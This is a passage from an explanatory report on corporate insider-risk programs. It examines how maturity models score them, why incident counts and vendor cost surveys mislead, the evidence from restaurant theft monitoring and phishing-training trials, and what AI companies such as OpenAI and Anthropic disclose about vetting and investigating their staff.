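### Scoring an 800-person company

In this invented example, a software company with 800 staff has a program manager, a small hub, awareness training and monitoring of large downloads. The program manager fills in CISA's form with help from HR and IT security. The table shows six of the 67 practices, with the criteria in CISA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Program Evaluation (IRMPE)* (2021):

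| Practice | Evidence for Yes | Evidence for Incomplete | What the company has | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document establishing the program | Formal approval | A draft | A charter signed by the chief executive | Yes |
| An inventory of critical hardware and software | An accurate list that someone maintains | A list with gaps | A list that omits the servers of a startup it bought in the spring | Incomplete |
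| Awareness training for everyone | Confirmation that everyone received it | A course, but no confirmation of delivery | Completion records for all 800 people | Yes |
| Insider-risk training for managers | A course for supervisors that all of them received | A course that misses some supervisors | Records for 70 of 90 managers | Incomplete |
| Timely resolution of cases | Confirmation that cases meet a set deadline | No deadline, or patchy tracking | Most cases close within a month, but there is no deadline | Incomplete |
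| Positive deterrence, including help with grievances | Written policies and management practices | Common practices that nobody has written down | Managers usually settle complaints well, without a written procedure | Incomplete |

Suppose the company answers Yes to 21 of the 24 questions on program management, 11 of the 12 on training and 26 of the 31 on data. It has 58 of the 67 practices fully in place, or 87%, but gets level 0 in all three domains. A company with no program would get the same levels. CISA's report also shows which goals each company has met, so management should read those results as well as the summary.

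The number of questions also affects the level. If a company had a 95% chance of having each practice in place, and the chances were independent, its chances of reaching level 1 would be:

- Personnel and training: 0.95¹² ≈ 54%
- Program management: 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%
- Data collection and analysis: 0.95³¹ ≈ 20%

Practices aren't independent, since a well-run company tends to have most of them, but a low level for data collection may still partly reflect that domain's longer list of practices. CISA recommends the scale for comparing domains, but management would learn more by comparing the individual answers.

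On SIFMA's scale, the same company would probably be at the developing stage, the second of five, because it has a formal program with dedicated staff, training and proactive monitoring. An executive could get a very different idea of the program depending on whether they heard only "zero" or only "two out of five."

CISA advises organizations to review each practice they marked No or Incomplete, decide whether they need it, and rank the gaps by risk and cost. It suggests level 2 in every domain as a typical early goal and warns against pursuing a higher level for its own sake.

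This company should fix the inventory first. The hub can't protect servers that nobody has reported to it, and the startup's staff may be worried about their jobs. Mergers and acquisitions are among the five most common sources of stress in CERT's cases, although they appear in only 43 incidents, against 375 for terminations. Training the other 20 managers and setting a deadline for cases should take a few weeks, and the grievance procedure will take longer. The company can ignore level 5 for now, since it has no separate business units that need their own versions of the program.

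### Benchmarks and vendors' models

A company may also want to know what its competitors do. SIFMA surveyed its members and found that the legal and HR departments each took part in the insider-risk program at 81% of firms, compliance at 73% and privacy at 70%. About 35% of firms placed the program mainly in information security, and about 70% updated the board or one of its committees at least twice a year. Internal auditors at just over half of firms looked at the program only occasionally or as part of another audit.

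These figures are a rough guide at best. SIFMA's *Best Practices for Insider Threats* reports that just over 25 firms completed the survey, so a single firm can move a percentage by almost four points. The 2024 guide may also be reusing data from a 2018 benchmarking survey, described in SIFMA's *Insider Threat*, in which about 70% of responding firms had a program. Firms that answer a survey on insider risk probably take the subject more seriously than those that don't.

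Even an accurate benchmark shows only which practices are common. If three in ten firms leave privacy staff out of their programs, that is not a reason for another firm to do the same.

Security vendors also publish maturity models and benchmarks. Veriato, which sells employee-monitoring software, surveyed 150 security professionals for its *Insider Threat Program Maturity Report 2019* and placed their programs on its own scale. Proofpoint, another security vendor, promised new survey data on the "gaps between confidence and capability" when it advertised a September 2026 webinar, *Benchmark Your Insider Risk Program*. The data may be sound, but a vendor benefits when customers find a gap that its products can fill, so it has a reason to set the top level where few companies can reach it without buying something.

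A buyer can check whether a maturity model favors software purchases by marking every step up the scale that requires new software. SIFMA's model wouldn't do especially well on this check, even though SIFMA is a trade association rather than a software vendor. Its third stage includes data loss prevention technology, its fourth advanced analytics and its fifth predictive analytics. Putting prediction at the top is questionable because even a good screen flags mostly innocent people.

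### How the models score trust and support

CISA scores programs partly on employee support. Two of the 24 program-management questions cover it, one on positive deterrence and one on employee assistance programs. Suggested evidence for positive deterrence includes a confidential grievance process, staff surveys that lead to a timely response, and training for managers on fairness and support.

A company can get a Yes for positive deterrence by documenting its policies, even if employees are afraid to use the grievance process. A company where people trust their managers but there are no written policies gets an Incomplete. For employee assistance, the company must offer a program and regularly tell staff about it. The criteria don't cover whether employees use the program, which matters because few do.

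Three of CERT's 22 practices address support for employees: managing problems in the work environment, organizing work to reduce stress and mistakes, and using positive incentives. But the guide has no scale, so a company that skips all three isn't rated any lower. Under element 7, which mentions employee well-being, the task force advises agencies to tell staff that a report can get help for a troubled colleague. None of its 19 elements covers whether employees believe this. SIFMA separately recommends fair disciplinary procedures, but its five stages have no criterion for fairness or support.

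A company that uses any of these models could also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they would report a serious concern about a colleague, and whether they expect the company to treat that colleague fairly. Management would learn more about trust from the answers than from writing another policy.

### What a high grade leaves open

CISA often grades a practice Incomplete when people follow it but haven't documented it. This is reasonable because written procedures help new staff handle cases consistently. But a program manager could write ten procedures in a month and raise the score without changing how anyone handles a case.

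The three possible answers also don't show how serious a problem is. One question covers whether the company follows privacy policies and whistleblower protections when it shares information. Under CISA's criteria, a company that sometimes violates them gets an Incomplete, the same grade as a company whose charter is still a draft. Management should treat the violation as an emergency, whatever the program's overall level.

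Self-scoring can also bias the grade. The person filling in the form may have built the program, and may score it high to get a good review or low to justify a larger budget. A company can have someone from another department check a sample of answers against the evidence, or bring in an outsider. The TVA Office of the Inspector General, for example, audited the program at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that had used the task force's model to plan it. The auditors did their fieldwork between June 2019 and February 2020 and found the program consistent with best practices in several areas. An audit like this can catch an inflated grade, but it can't show that the best practices themselves reduce harm.

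The choice of practices rests largely on expert judgment. The task force developed its framework through working groups and focus groups with agency staff. SIFMA explains that a firm can build its own model by collecting recommendations from several guides, sorting them by subject, removing duplicates and having experts agree on a level for each. None of these steps requires anyone to check whether organizations at higher levels have fewer incidents. Experts may well be right about many practices, particularly simple ones such as cutting off access when someone leaves. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the order of the levels, because they may all have read the same guides.

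In a Spanish-language flyer, CISA (2024) describes its tool's result as a numerical indicator of an organization's vulnerability to an insider incident. The user guide calls the levels an approximation of maturity. This more cautious description is better, because the invented company's three zeros don't mean it is as vulnerable as a company with no program.

To test whether grades predict harm, researchers would have to grade many organizations, follow them for years and count their incidents. They would also have to adjust for mature programs detecting a larger share of their incidents. CISA can't use its own tool's results for this because it doesn't collect or store users' answers. That policy probably makes organizations more willing to answer honestly.

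An organization can at least track its own results over time. CISA's level 4 requires regular reviews of effectiveness. Its suggested measures include insider incidents that reveal gaps in prevention or detection, the share of program activities that have been assessed in some way, and the share of staff who have taken the training. A company could reach level 4 by tracking only those two shares.

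## Measuring whether programs reduce incidents

A high maturity grade doesn't show whether a program prevents harm. To find that out, a company would need to know how many incidents it has, including those nobody noticed, and how many it would have had without the program. Most programs instead count things that are easier to measure, such as completed courses and closed cases. Better evidence exists on two narrower subjects, theft monitoring in restaurants and training against phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file).

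### What programs measure

A program's figures can describe what its staff do, how well they handle cases, how much harm insiders cause, or what the program does to everyone else:

| Kind of measure | Examples | Why a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Staff trained, alerts reviewed, share of computers monitored | The training may not change what anyone does |
| Process | Time from referral to decision, share of cases with a recorded reason for the outcome | The hub can decide faster by checking less |
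| Outcome | Confirmed thefts and leaks, the value of what the company lost | The company may have missed most of its incidents |
| Side effects | Trust in the hub, use of counseling, resignations by people the hub investigated and cleared | The unhappiest employees may skip the survey |

A company could improve every activity and process figure and still lose its source code.

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American trade association, asked people who run insider-risk programs how they measure them. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), it reports that only 32% said they could determine whether their program was effective. More than half said they were working on it, and the rest weren't sure where to start. The survey was informal and INSA doesn't give the number of respondents, so the comments are more useful than the percentages.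 One person wrote, "We have no way to measure this," and hoped the training was keeping people out of trouble, but had received no reports. Another said their company saw the program as just having a plan on file and didn't give them the time or resources to run it properly.

INSA lists 19 example metrics, most of which measure activity or time, such as alerts per analyst or the average length of a case. The metrics closest to outcomes are the sensitivity and value of files that employees mishandled or took. INSA advises programs to watch for harm that the programs themselves cause, including interference with whistleblowers and damage to relations with employees, but none of the 19 metrics measures such harm.

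One of INSA's examples shows how easy it is to read too much into a count. An invented company notices that more employees are trying to connect banned storage devices, so it clarifies its policy and adds training. Attempts fall by 25% over the next several quarters, and the program manager reports this to the board as a success. The changes may have worked, but the manager acted because the count was unusually high, and unusually high counts tend to fall anyway. Some employees may also have switched to personal email.

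*Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019), from CERT at the Software Engineering Institute, groups metrics under coverage (the share of systems that the program monitors), latency (the time between a malicious act and its discovery), compliance (the share of required controls in place) and impact, which includes the number of incidents prevented. INSA concedes that metrics can't prove that number.

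CERT also warns that too many false positives can waste investigators' time, alienate employees, drive away good staff, lead to lawsuits and even make threats worse. Since most of the people a screen flags are innocent, a program should track what happens to them. If it counts only the alerts it reviews, every false alarm will count as completed work.

Executives also often ask for a return on investment. Trzeciak says in *Measuring the Effectiveness of a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Programme* (2024) that any such figure calculated before a program starts rests almost entirely on conjecture. For a running program, Trzeciak suggests adding up the value of the data that insiders tried to take, or multiplying the number of incidents by an average loss. Both methods probably overstate the return, because they assume that every attempt would have succeeded without the program and cost the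 company the full amount.

### Why incident counts mislead

Serious incidents are rare, so a company may go years without one whether or not its program works. Many are never found. For example, an engineer who copies a design before joining a competitor may leave no sign that anyone notices, and the competitor won't report it.

A good program also finds more of the incidents that do happen. Suppose a company has four serious incidents a year and finds 40% of them. It then starts a program that halves the number of incidents and finds 80% of the rest:

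- Before: 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 recorded incidents a year
- After: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 recorded incidents a year

If a program halved the number of incidents but doubled the share detected, the company's records would show no change. If it doubled detection without preventing anything, recorded incidents would double from 1.6 to 3.2, and the program would look harmful. The number of reports from staff can mislead in a similar way, because it can rise while wrongdoing falls.

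Trzeciak expects a new program to detect many incidents and a mature one to detect fewer, because prevention has improved. That may well be right, but it lets a manager attribute a rising count to better detection and a falling one to better prevention. The manager should write down beforehand what result would count as a failure.

Prevented harm leaves no record. If an angry employee gets the leave he asked for and never steals anything, nobody can tell whether he would have stolen something without it.

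Timing can make a program look better than it is. In the Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report*, 57% of respondents said that past incidents, at their own organization or a peer's, were a reason for their program. A company that starts a program after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer incidents the next year, even if the program has no effect.

### How long one company would have to wait

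Suppose the company finds every incident, and a new program cuts serious incidents from an average of four a year to two. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

Over T years before the program and T years after it, the company expects 4T and 2T incidents. The expected difference is 2T, and its variance is 4T + 2T = 6T. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, using a two-sided test, the expected difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations:

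2T = 2.80 × √(6T)

T = 2.80² × 6 / 2² ≈ 11.8

The company would need about 12 years of data before the program and 12 years after it. With less, it would probably miss the improvement:

| Years of data on each side | Approximate chance of detecting the drop from 4 to 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 81% |

The calculation approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal one, so the figures for short periods are rough.

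A drop from four incidents one year to two the next is weak evidence that a program works. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, six incidents over two years would still split 4–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, 69% of the time. Failure to find a significant drop after three years is also almost no evidence of whether the program works.

Four serious incidents a year is a lot for one company. If the rate fell from 0.4 to 0.2 a year, detecting the drop would take about 118 years of data from before the program and another 118 from after it began. Even at four incidents a year, detecting a reduction of a quarter would take 55 years of data from each period. No company stays the same for that long, so even a statistically significant drop might have some other cause.

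### The Ponemon cost figures

The most widely quoted figures on insider risk come from the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm. In its 2025 study, the average organization spent $17.4 million a year on insider incidents and took 81 days to contain one, according to DTEX's *Ponemon Cybersecurity Report* (2025). This appears to be the source of the 81 days that CISA cites. In the newest edition, the figures are $19.5 million and 67 days, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). DTEX sells insider-risk software and sponsored both editions. Proofpoint, which sells similar products, sponsored the 2022 edition.

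For the 2022 report, Ponemon Institute interviewers asked IT and security staff to estimate each type of cost by marking a point on a line between a lower and an upper limit, and didn't collect accounting records. The questions covered four weeks, and the researchers scaled the answers up to a year, so an error of $100,000 in the four-week estimate becomes $1.3 million. Ponemon describes its sampling as unscientific, says margins of error and confidence intervals can't be applied to the results, and expects the sample to lean toward companies with more mature programs. The limitations section gives the sample as 159 companies, but the results cover 278, perhaps because Ponemon reused the text from an earlier edition.

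Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) defines incidents broadly. It includes thefts of employee logins by outsiders, and it attributes 53% of incidents to negligence. A company worried about a researcher stealing trade secrets learns little from an average made up largely of careless mistakes. The totals are also hard to reconcile, because the study analyzed 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations, or about 21 each, but its headline average is 25.4.

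The 2026 study included only organizations that had experienced at least one material insider incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are among companies in general. It would also have excluded any company whose program had prevented them all.

DTEX, which sponsored the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), reports that programs each prevented seven incidents and avoided $8.2 million in costs on average in 2025. Its web page for the report advertises the return on insider-risk management as "Now Proven". The figures are presumably estimates by the people interviewed, since nobody can count incidents that didn't happen. They imply that a prevented incident would have cost about $1.2 million, 50% more than the average incident that did happen. This could be because programs stop the worst incidents, but people may also overestimate the harm they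 think they prevented.

The institute's founder interprets the same study more pessimistically, writing in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* that organizations are not making progress in reducing the cost or frequency of incidents (Ponemon, 2026). The share of companies with more than 20 incidents a year rose from 57% to 68%. Insider risk's share of IT security budgets rose from 8.2% in 2023 to about 19% in 2025, but average costs still rose by a fifth. The study is weak evidence either way on whether programs work, because better detection could have raised the incident count and each edition surveys a different set of companies.

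The figures on containment have a similar weakness. Annual costs averaged $14.2 million where containment took less than 30 days and $21.9 million where it took more than 90. Quick containment may save money, but simple incidents also cost less and are quicker to contain. A company could use the Ponemon figures as a rough record of what security staff at large organizations believe incidents cost, but it shouldn't multiply them by its own case count to calculate a return on investment.

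### Theft monitoring in restaurants

The closest thing to a causal test of insider monitoring is *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), which studied 392 American casual restaurants in five chains that adopted software called Restaurant Guard. The software searches sales records for known methods of theft. In the most common one, a waiter takes payment for a drink, moves the drink to a new customer's bill and keeps the difference. Managers got a weekly report naming the waiters involved.

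The restaurants started at different times, in an order that depended mostly on the vendor's installation schedule, not on how much theft each restaurant had. The researchers could therefore compare the change at restaurants that had just started with the change over the same weeks at restaurants that hadn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes seasonal effects and lasting differences between restaurants.

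The vendor also ran its software on sales records from before each restaurant adopted the product. The researchers could therefore measure theft the same way before and after adoption, so better detection did not raise the later count. Few insider-risk programs can make this comparison.

Detectable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, far more than the measured fall in theft could explain. The software caught only blatant theft, so it may have deterred a lot of theft that it couldn't detect. Waiters who could no longer steal may also have worked harder for tips. The restaurants began receiving productivity rankings at the same time, which might have raised sales. But Pierce and colleagues found similar gains among bartenders, whom the rankings didn't cover.

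The improvement came almost entirely from existing staff changing their behavior. Managers seem to have fired few people, and many told staff about the new system instead. Workers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, apparently by choice. The later journal version of *Cleaning House* considers other explanations for the rise in productivity, including a greater sense of fairness.

This is good evidence that monitoring a specific, clearly dishonest act can reduce it, especially if employees know about the monitoring. It supports narrow monitoring, such as logging when employees copy sensitive files, more than general surveillance, which increased cheating in the experiment by Thiel and colleagues.

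The result probably applies best to frequent, small-scale misconduct, such as false expense claims or looking through customer records out of curiosity. It is much weaker evidence about espionage or sabotage. Waiters stole small sums often and could make up some of the lost income honestly, while a spy expects monitoring and plans around it. The study also had no way to detect whether employees switched to stealing food or stock. Similarly, an insider who finds downloads blocked may photograph the screen instead.

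### Trials of phishing training

Training staff to avoid mistakes is another common part of a program, and phishing trials test it. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a trial in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page whenever they fell for one of the emails. It also randomly divided employees into three groups, two of which saw a warning above each simulated email.

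| What employees saw | Clicks on simulated phishing emails |
|---|---|
| No training page | 3,087 |
| A training page after falling for an email | 3,593 |
| No warning | 3,964 |
| A short warning | 1,427 |
| A detailed warning | 1,289 |

In a phishing study by Lain and colleagues, the half of employees assigned to a training page clicked on simulated phishing emails 16% more often than the other half, and were 27% more likely to then do something dangerous, such as entering a password. The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's security would protect them. Reading the page was voluntary, so the result doesn't rule out that better training could help. Warnings on emails cut clicks by about two-thirds, and detailed warnings were not statistically significantly more effective than short ones.

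The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and enough of them used it that security staff could spot a new campaign within minutes. Employees kept reporting them throughout the 15 months.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial with more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Over eight months, training reduced the average failure rate by about 2%. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course showed no sign of doing better.

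One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain's group, found a small benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, people who only received an email warning them about the consequences of failing again did just as well, so the reminder seems to have mattered more than the training content.

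Ho and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study of 7,089 Korean organizations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But a well-run organization may both train its staff more and have better technical defenses, so the randomized trials are more convincing evidence about the effect of training.

The hospital trial also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. Dull emails fooled only 1% or 2% of recipients, while the most effective fooled more than 30%. A company could therefore appear to improve its staff's performance just by sending easier tests each month. Only a control group that receives the same emails would reveal that the tests had become easier.

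These results apply most directly to negligent insiders and those tricked by outsiders. They don't show whether a course can deter a thief or persuade someone to report a colleague. Annual insider-risk training often takes the same form as the hospital security course that made no visible difference, so a 100% completion rate is weak evidence that the training works. The success of the email warnings suggests that a short prompt when someone copies a sensitive file might help more, and a company could test that.

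### Studies a company could run

One company can't measure its effect on rare disasters, but it can find out whether parts of its program work.

#### Staggered rollout

A company could introduce the prompt in one division at a time, in random order. As in the restaurants, it could then compare divisions that have the prompt with those still waiting. It should log copying the same way everywhere from the start, and tell employees about the logging, so that only the prompt changes. It should also start basic protections for the most sensitive files everywhere at once.

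The outcome should be something common, such as copying restricted files without permission. If that happens 400 times a year and the prompt reduces it by a quarter, the Poisson formula gives about seven months on each side instead of decades. In practice the comparison would take longer, because one person may copy files many times in a week and employees in different divisions talk to each other. The company would also be assuming that less careless copying means less theft, which may not be true.

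#### Planted test cases

Planted cases are the best way to find out how much the hub misses. An employee who has agreed to take part might use an ordinary account to download marked files that contain nothing valuable. Someone outside the hub keeps the list of tests and can stop one before it affects anybody's job.

If the hub catches 16 of 20 test cases, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Repeating the exercise each year would help the company judge whether a rise in recorded incidents came from better detection.

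Tests of insider-threat tools have to resemble real cases. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (Greitzer and Ferryman, 2013) describes a test of a program that looks for worrying personality traits in people's writing. Greitzer and Ferryman added texts by six notorious people, including Benedict Arnold, Adolf Hitler and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, to emails from 167 ordinary senders. The program ranked nearly all six at the extremes. But as Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge, the added texts differed from the emails in format and era, so the program may have detected little more than those differences.

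Tests can also upset people. The company in the phishing trial had to cancel a test email from a fake chief executive because it caused too much confusion.

#### Blind review of closed cases

Outside reviewers could read a sample of closed cases, with the employee's name and the hub's decision removed, and say what the hub should have done. The sample should mix ordinary cases with any in which the employee later did harm. Reviewers shouldn't know how any case ended, so that hindsight doesn't affect their judgment.

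At least two people should review each case separately. In another test that Greitzer and Ferryman describe, ten experts rated the risk in 24 written scenarios. Their agreement was fairly high, at 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1, but experts can agree and still be wrong. A review can show whether the hub treats similar cases alike and gives good reasons for its decisions, but it can't find people who never came to the hub's attention.

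#### Pooled data

The 12 years in the Poisson calculation can be spread across several companies. If 12 similar companies each had four incidents a year and their programs all halved that number, one year before the programs started and one year after would provide the same amount of data. Including more companies would allow for differences between them, and some should start their programs later to serve as a comparison.

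To calculate an incident rate, companies would need to agree on what counts as an incident and send their figures to a neutral organization that keeps company names secret. They would also have to report years with no incidents and the number of people who had access. Firms can share sensitive loss data, as shown by the 10,402 cyber insurance claims that NetDiligence (2025) analyzed. But insurance claims, like CERT's collection of cases, leave out the companies where nothing happened, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

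#### Staff surveys and departures

Anonymous surveys, like the US government's on fraud and waste, can reveal incidents that the hub doesn't know about. A company can also ask employees whether they trust the hub and would feel safe using the counseling service. A survey before the program starts gives the company a baseline for later answers.

Some side effects are much easier to measure than prevented incidents, because false alarms are common. In the invented company of 5,000 people, the screen wrongly flags about 100 employees a year. If 10% of employees normally resign in a year but 20% of those 100 do, the company would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The flag might not be the cause, since people about to resign often download more files. The company should therefore compare the wrongly flagged employees with colleagues in similar jobs whose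 downloads fell just below the threshold for a flag.

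## What AI companies disclose about their programs

Leading AI companies have said publicly that they vet staff, restrict access to sensitive work and investigate insiders, but they have said much less about what happens to an employee who comes under suspicion. Most of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements, press reports and Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. The ads need care because they describe work a company wants done, and the company may never fill the post. Many are undated, and some are copies posted on other websites.

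### Hiring from intelligence agencies

AI companies hired many more counterintelligence staff in 2026 than in 2025. Reuters published the counts on November 12, 2026, using data from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforces. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, repeated them in Fortune two days later:

| Company | Hired in 2024 | Hired in 2025 | Hired in 2026, to early November |
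|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Security hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI rose about 2.4-fold, with several weeks of the year still to go. Both companies were growing quickly, so the share of new staff who work on security may have risen by less. The counts also don't show how many of the security hires stayed.

Counterintelligence overlaps only partly with insider risk, so the count might include someone who tracks foreign hackers and leave out an HR investigator who handles insider cases. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so the companies are clearly willing to spend money on the problem, but hiring doesn't show whether their programs work.

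### OpenAI

OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined the board in 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of November 24, 2026, that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. OpenAI's offices have turnstiles and "tented spaces", and its private meeting rooms are in a separate area from the public ones and have different access rules. The newspaper cited a person familiar with the company's plans.

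OpenAI's job ads give a better idea of how it investigates. Its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* writes and tests rules to detect threats ranging from abuse of access and theft of intellectual property to new risks in AI infrastructure. The engineer supplies evidence to HR, lawyers and other investigators. The engineer must also balance controls against "user friction", so OpenAI gives at least some weight to the inconvenience for honest staff.

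A second ad, OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, concerns leaks and theft involving unreleased hardware. OpenAI wrote that it was seeking to build this capability, so it probably didn't have much of one yet. The investigator would combine badge records, visitor logs, data from employees' devices, shipping records and information about who communicated with whom. Federal programs require the same pooling of records, although here it also covers suppliers and vendors. The investigator would also write playbooks and standards for handling evidence. These could naturally include rules on who approves a search or when an employee gets to respond, but the ad doesn't mention either.

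Other roles include *Senior Global Security Investigator*, who handles cases that last several months, and OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator*, whose duties include developing a set of warning signs and promoting a security-first culture. OpenAI asks candidates for *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* to have Top Secret eligibility and a recent counterintelligence polygraph. OpenAI evidently does highly classified work or expects to, so the federal rules for contractors would apply to its cleared staff.

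The ads are undated, so they can't show whether OpenAI changed its program after its investigations of staff in autumn 2026, or after the earlier employee warnings described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

### Anthropic

Anthropic's job ad *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* describes an Insider Risk Team whose job is to deter, identify, investigate and reduce risks to the company's people, data and infrastructure. Its investigators work with IT, lawyers, HR and the security staff who respond to attacks. They use software that collects activity logs, flags sensitive files leaving the company and looks for unusual behavior. They also interview employees, and candidates should have at least five years' experience of investigative interviews. In another ad, Anthropic asks for experience examining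 phones and Macs for evidence.

Anthropic expects investigators to use Claude, its own AI model, to speed up their work. This could help innocent employees if someone checks the ordinary explanations for a download within an hour instead of a week. It could also let a small team open many more inquiries. The ad doesn't specify who has to check the model's conclusions about a person.

In 2025, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include former senator Roy Blunt, former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former National Security Agency cybersecurity director Dave Luber. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

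In the registration statement it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic said that people have sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to try. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff. Companies usually list everything that might go wrong in these filings, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, but Anthropic presents the false applicants as something that has already happened.

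Vetting can't help an employee under pressure, though it might stop an impostor. Anthropic's investigators assess outside threats to employees, which may include such pressure, but the ad doesn't describe what protection an employee who came forward would get.

Anthropic's first annual report should disclose a little more. SEC rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees that work. The rules don't require companies to cover counseling or appeals.

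### Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia

Google DeepMind also has an insider-risk program. Its *Research Security Manager* will "drive the maturation" of that program with Google's security teams and run security education. The job is a 12-month contract, which is short for someone who has to win the trust of researchers and managers. DeepMind can draw on the security staff of Google, a much larger company, but outsiders can't easily tell whether DeepMind or Google would decide a case.

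According to the Financial Times, Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This reduces the number of people who could overhear or photograph sensitive information, but it doesn't address the risk of theft by people who work in the building, who have the most access to that information.

Nvidia's experience raises the question of how to handle concerns about executives. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost the job in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of passing information to China. Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised, and China denies any espionage. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, recommends teaching executives to recognize manipulation and giving other people a way to intervene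 when the boss won't listen. A rule that sends concerns about executives to a board committee would provide a way to intervene. Companies could easily publish such a rule, since it reveals nothing useful to a spy.

### RAND's security levels and the companies' promises

Some companies also make commitments about insiders in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage dangerous AI capabilities. Several of these build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organization. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND set out five security levels, according to the strongest attacker that a company should be able to stop:

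| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND recommended that developers set up insider threat programs and reduce the number of people who can access model weights. It includes insiders among the threats at its security level 3, but an insider who works for a foreign government may be much harder to stop, because the government can supply training, tools and money.

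Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes least-privilege access, giving people only the access their work requires. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that outside researchers asked for more such limits after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer.

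Anthropic has been unusually open about a gap in its defenses against insiders. In May 2025, it amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats covered by the security standard it was about to apply to its strongest model. Admitting that it can't yet stop a skilled insider gives regulators and customers more useful information than promising "strict" controls would, though critics could fairly say that Anthropic relaxed a commitment just before it had to meet it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the exclusion may no longer describe its defenses. Its 2026 filing suggests that the danger from states remains.

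### How much of a program is visible

These documents cover some parts of an insider-risk program much better than others:

| Part of a program | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|
| Central team | Anthropic names a team and Google DeepMind a program. OpenAI and Anthropic list departments that investigators work with, but not who decides a case. |
| Monitoring and investigation | Activity logs, detection rules, interviews and examination of devices |
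| Reporting | OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns about the company. Reports about a colleague's behavior get little attention. |
| Manager training | General security awareness, with no course for managers described |
| Employee assistance | OpenAI's benefits include mental health support and up to eight weeks of paid medical and caregiver leave. |
| Discipline and appeals | Not described |
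| Outcome figures | None |

The companies may well have the parts that their job ads leave out. Job ads make any program look more investigative than it is, because a company has to recruit investigators from outside but can assign appeals to an HR manager who already works there. Large employers also commonly offer counseling without mentioning it in an ad for a security engineer.

The job ads for OpenAI's detection engineer and hardware investigator and for Anthropic's investigator all list lawyers and HR as partners. None mentions privacy staff, a psychologist or anyone who protects whistleblowers, the people most likely to object to a search or suggest an innocent explanation. An ad doesn't necessarily name everyone in a hub, so these people may still be involved.

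Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret. A thief who knew that copying 50 gigabytes triggers an alert would copy less than that. That reason doesn't apply to the right to appeal, the separation between counselors and investigators, or the number of employees the hub cleared last year. Publishing those details would help job applicants and the board.

### European and Californian rules

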